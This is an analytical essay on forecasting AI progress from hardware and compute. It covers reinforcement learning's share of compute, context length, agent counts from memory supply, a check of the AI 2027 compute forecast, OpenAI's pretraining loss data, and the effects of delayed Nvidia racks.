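If reinforcement learning's share of computing rises from 1% to 50%, it gets 50 times as much computing without any new chips. After that, its share can at most double, so growth beyond that requires a larger total computing budget. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the total benefit of this shift at less than a year of progress.

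The slowdown had not begun by November 2026, when METR was still measuring tenfold annual growth. The prediction could still come true in 2027. Better pretraining may also have replaced the gains from reinforcement learning as they faded.

### Longer working memory

In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI expects long contexts to be crucial to extending AI to tasks that last weeks or months. The forecast assumes that context windows will keep growing, though at only a fraction of the 30-fold yearly rate, and that models can learn from their contents. But so far, models have learned to do longer tasks without longer windows. The leading companies' windows have stayed at about a million tokens while METR's time horizons rose from one hour to 27 hours.

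That may get harder as tasks get longer. In the earlier coding-agent example, eight hours of a programmer's work took up 500,000 tokens. At that rate, a 27-hour task would need 1.7 million tokens and a month's work about 11 million. Anyone who forecasts that agents will complete month-long tasks therefore has to assume longer context windows, good summaries of past work, or a way to divide the work among several agents.

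### More agents at once

Companies can add chips much faster than a country can add workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* suggests that the economy could therefore grow many times faster than it does now, if a shortage of labour limits growth and AI can fully substitute for people.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how large this workforce could be. They start with shipments of HBM, because its supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make:

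> number of agents = HBM shipped ÷ HBM per GB300 × agents each GB300 can run

Chips made with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run an estimated 30 to 170 million agents at once on today's most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a full-time employee, so Stewart equates these agents to 140 to 720 million full-time workers.

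The number of agents that a given set of chips can run depends heavily on the model. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The higher number is physically plausible. On the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, a GB300 rack used 11 watts per agent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so 1.9 billion agents would need 21 gigawatts for the chips and their memory. Nesov estimates that two leading laboratories might together have about that much at the end of 2027. But contexts in that benchmark average only 27,000 tokens, and longer contexts would need more power.

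These are estimates of supply. Training and research will take many of the chips, and data centres may not be ready in time for the rest. Stewart says the open question is whether there will be demand for so many agents.

An hour of an agent's time may also be worth much less than an hour of a person's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. For September 2026, the forecasts imply that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

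The two kinds of figures measure different things. Benchmark tasks have clear goals, while employees give vague instructions and, as Naam's critics point out, sometimes ask for things that can't be done. Even so, an agent that needs checking every few minutes can't replace a full-time worker, however many hours it runs. More agents would help most with work that people can divide into small pieces and check easily.

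### Checking the *AI 2027* forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman in 2027. They later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement published with the scenario in April 2025, estimates how much computing would be available. The main equation is simple:

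> annual growth in the world's AI computing = 1.35 (better chips) × 1.65 (more chips) = about 2.2

Dean assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, and predicts that it will rise from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Several of these numbers can now be checked.

| Measure | Forecast of April 2025 | What happened |
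|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Annual growth of the stock | 2.25-fold | About 3.3-fold since 2022, 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year in May |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate at the end of 2026 | $50 billion | $65 billion at Anthropic in early October |

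Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from too high a figure and expected growth to be too slow. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, puts growth at 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of 20 million at the end of 2025 implies about 6 million at the end of 2024, but Dean assumed 8.5 million. The forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 now looks low, since 2.6-fold growth would bring the stock to 52 million.

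Counting H100 equivalents understates how many agents newer chips can run, because a GB300's lead over an H100 is about ten times larger on Epoch AI's index than in 8-bit speed. Computing speed is therefore a weaker proxy for inference capacity than Dean suggests in calling it "a strong proxy".

In the scenario's most important and least tested claim about computing, Dean expects a leading company to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing. By speed alone, the copies would equal 50 million people. Research experiments would use 35% of the company's computing, and generating training data would use 20%. The estimate assumes great progress in algorithms as well as chips, so an accurate count of chips is little evidence of whether it will come true.

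Observers disagree about whether AI's abilities are ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario or behind it. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But by Naam's comparison, the scenario implied task horizons more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google.

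### What OpenAI's loss data imply

OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The ratio is between 4 and 10, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

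OpenAI's flat years and the sharp drop that followed are hard to explain with hardware alone. The computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, without a sudden jump in February 2026. Under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing, so progress should slow unless computing grows faster. A forecaster who relied on those laws would have missed both the flat years and the drop.

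In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, while research ideas and chips accumulated. When OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of improvements and then train larger models in quick succession. Spud, a model that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research, appeared at about the time the loss began to fall faster.

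On this account, hardware determined how far OpenAI could go, but not when. The date also roughly matches Nesov's argument about racks, since operators had enough of them by 2026 to serve larger models. Both explanations suggest a one-time gain that may not recur the next year. They don't rule out a contribution from AI systems that do research themselves.

Some of the pattern could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. Anthropic has also published its loss, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. Anthropic had less to catch up on because it had kept improving while OpenAI had not.

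Techkoll reports that two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no break similar to the faster fall in loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that these indexes let models write as much as they need. Ability could therefore rise while loss stays flat, as happened between GPT-4o and o3.

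If that is correct, a forecast based only on training compute leaves out a large part of what hardware contributes. It would also need to include how many tokens a model can practically generate, which depends on memory bandwidth and the size of the cache.

### Data, slow experiments and new algorithms

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models that paired model designs with public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. If data was the main source of progress, and laboratories have already used most of the internet, that progress could stall.

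Patel and Han give several reasons for caution. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred-millionth of the number Nesov assumes for 2026. Large models probably benefit less from careful filtering, and better designs may matter most because they make very large training runs possible. Laboratories also use synthetic data, which the experiment didn't test. Nesov's forecast already allows for scarce data, but his reduction from 30 to 20 is a guess and could be far too small if synthetic data is poor.

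Slow experiments, the obstacle Noam Brown raised, are a more basic problem because extra chips don't remove the wait for results. If each experiment takes three weeks and depends on the one before, a team can run about 17 a year.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best available reply. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research and found no bottleneck that would prevent more. Anthropic had METR remove some evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

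The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation for the same trend. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI could do little research. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps only because it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its speedup would be weak evidence that research done by AI can overcome slow experiments.

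New algorithms could make hardware forecasts too low. Redwood Research cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed to reach a given loss falls about threefold a year. Over two years, that would multiply Nesov's 20-fold gain by up to nine, although some of the improvement overlaps with the higher parameter ratio he already counts. Nesov accepts that algorithmic advances can come suddenly and upset any such forecast. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of them could come as early as 2027.

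### A one-year delay in Nesov's forecast

If only Nvidia's Kyber racks slip by a year, a laboratory can still pretrain its 2028 model with the same number of operations, but it may have to use 8 total parameters per active parameter instead of 30. If the training data centres are also a year late, the laboratory can pretrain the 2028 model with only the number of operations planned for 2027.

The table applies Nesov's discount for scarce data in proportion to the shortfall in each case. The last column uses the forum post's relation between training compute and task length.

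| Case | Pretraining operations, compared with 2026 | Total parameters per active one | Effective compute, compared with 2026 | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's forecast for 2028 | 15× | 30 | about 20× | 4.5–8× |
| Kyber racks a year late | 15× | 8 | about 11× | 3.4–5.3× |
| Kyber racks and training data centres a year late | 4.6× | 8 | about 4× | 2–2.6× |

If pretraining were the only source of progress, late racks would set the 2028 model back by about five months, and the wider delay by about 13. At the pace METR measures, a laboratory would make up the lost task length in about two months for the racks and four to six for the wider delay.

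The shorter estimates assume that everything else continues at full speed. This is reasonable if only the largest racks are late, because laboratories can still run experiments and reinforcement learning on their existing systems. It is much less reasonable if the training data centres are late, because research would have to compete for the same chips.
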